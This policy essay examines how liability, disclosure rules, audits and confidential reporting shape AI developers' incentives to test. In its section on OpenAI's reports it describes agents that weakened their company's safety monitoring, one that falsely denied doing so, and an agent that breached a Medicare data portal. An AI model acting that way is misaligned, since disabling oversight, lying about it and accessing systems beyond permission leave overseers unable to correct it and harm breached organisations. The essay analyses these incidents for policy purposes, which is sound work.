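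A bank that had to publish its age gap could similarly discourage older applicants with complicated finances from applying, and a developer could publish only the tests its model does well on. Part of this problem is easier to solve for machines, because a regulator can give every lender's model the same 500 loan files, including difficult ones, whereas nobody can have every surgeon in the state operate on the same 100 patients. The regulator can keep the files secret so that nobody trains on them, but would still have to check whom each bank discourages from applying.

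### OpenAI's reports and a late warning to Australia

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misconduct by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Four days later it described two more recent cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI admitted it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

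Other companies can use these reports to search their own logs for the same behaviour. A company worried about lawsuits might not make such admissions. But a count of cases doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs, and OpenAI decided what to publish, so its agents may behave no worse than those of a developer that has published nothing. Customers who avoided the developer with the longest list would be punishing honesty, which would give other developers a reason to publish less.

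Disclosure worked badly in Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June but the government heard about it only in September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A public report months later is of little use to anyone whose system has been breached, because they need to know quickly to find out what the intruder saw and prevent another breach.

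California's 15-day rule would probably not have helped. An intrusion with minor effects falls outside most of the rule's definition of a critical safety incident, and reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. To prevent such delays, a law would have to cover smaller incidents and require the developer to tell the organisation affected.

### Penalising the failure to test

A legislature could remove the advantage of ignorance by penalising companies that don't test. Ramakrishnan suggests making a developer that loses a lawsuit pay extra if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired competent independent investigators. Because customers so rarely win, the extra payment in the bank's case would have to exceed $5.5 million, which is more than the customers' whole loss. If a regulator could check every bank, a fine of just over $55,000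 for not testing would have the same effect.

Ramakrishnan doubts that penalties after the event would be enough, partly because the worst harms would bankrupt a developer before it could pay for them. He wants the law to require investigation beforehand, with outsiders checking that developers do it properly. Medicine is the best precedent, since drug companies can't sell a new drug without running expensive trials that may go badly. Some public bodies are already under a similar rule. South Wales Police broke its equality duty simply by failing to check its facial recognition software for bias. But a company can satisfy a duty to test by running a test designed to find nothing.

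### Protecting companies that find their own faults

Texas has taken the opposite approach. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025 and in effect since January 2026, protects a company from liability under the act if it discovers its violation through testing, including red-teaming. But the act prohibits only a few uses of AI, such as deliberate unlawful discrimination, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The protection doesn't cover ordinary negligence claims, which are Ramakrishnan's concern.

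Protection from lawsuits wouldn't persuade the bank in the example to test before launch, because most of the bank's cost is the repair. If the protection didn't depend on repairing the fault, the bank could spend $5,000 on a test, leave the fault in place and still be protected. Protection matters more once a model has been in use for a year, when a test might prove the case of everyone the model has already harmed. A reasonable compromise would be to spare a company fines and punitive damages if it promptly reports and repairs what it finds, but still make it compensate the people harmed.

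Viscusi's own proposal concerns cost calculations. If a company analysed a precaution using government methods and found that it wasn't worth its cost, the company could use the analysis in its defence, but the injured person couldn't introduce it against the company. A company that found the precaution worthwhile and still left it out would get no protection.

Some evidence suggests that protection works if companies also fear inspection, since leniency means little to a company that doesn't expect to be caught. America's Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for firms that report their own violations. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had immunity from prosecution, and also if the agency had recently taken enforcement action against them.

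### Audits that reassure without informing

Outside auditors could prevent companies from choosing easy tests, but only if they apply a strict enough standard. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines audits of genotyping software, which American forensic laboratories use to estimate how strongly a DNA sample links a suspect to a crime. A laboratory must test the software before using it, partly to find out which kinds of sample it can handle. Some federal judges have excluded results because the sample fell outside the range the laboratory had tested.

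Jin and colleagues compared five published audits with the national standard and found that all five could count as compliant. Yet none used the errors it found to set limits on the software's use, and the reports left out details that an outsider would need to check their claims. This was possible because the standard's instructions to "address" or "consider" a subject were vague enough to follow with little or no testing. One court nevertheless treated compliance as a reason to admit the software's results. Such an audit can do more harm than no audit, because it may lead a judge to trust software they would otherwise have questioned.

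Illinois could have a similar problem. DLA Piper (2026) says the auditor will check whether a developer complies with the law's section on frameworks, the documents in which developers describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The developer hires the auditor. It also writes its own framework, so the auditor might truthfully report that the developer had followed a weak one.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report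 falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

Regulators could check an AI auditor by including a model with a hidden fault in the auditor's ordinary work, without saying which model it is, and seeing whether the auditor finds the fault. This check has no close equivalent for factories. Sheshadri and colleagues have already built models with hidden faults for testing auditing tools.

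### Confidential reports, as in aviation

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for such near misses. It removes the names from reports and shares the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though not for an accident or a crime.

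The system has received more than two million reports, so the promise of protection evidently persuades people to come forward. It's harder to say how many accidents the reports have prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same period. NASA also warns that voluntary reports can't show how often a problem occurs.

California has copied the confidentiality but not the protection from penalties. The public can't obtain incident reports through records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even the versions sent to legislators may leave out what companies call trade secrets. From January 2027, the state will publish a yearly summary that combines the reports and removes names (reporting section, reproduced by Counsel Stack). That may be too slow and too general for a developer that needs to know this month which instruction made a rival's agent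 switch off its monitoring. Promptly sending other developers an anonymous description of each incident would be closer to what NASA does.

Confidential reporting suits near misses better than cases of harm. When an agent almost opens the wrong customer's file, the bank gets a useful warning, and it may be more willing to share that warning if nobody publishes its name. But if the bank discovers that its model refused the shop owner because of her age, it should tell her. Until she knows, she can't challenge the refusal or apply again on fair terms.
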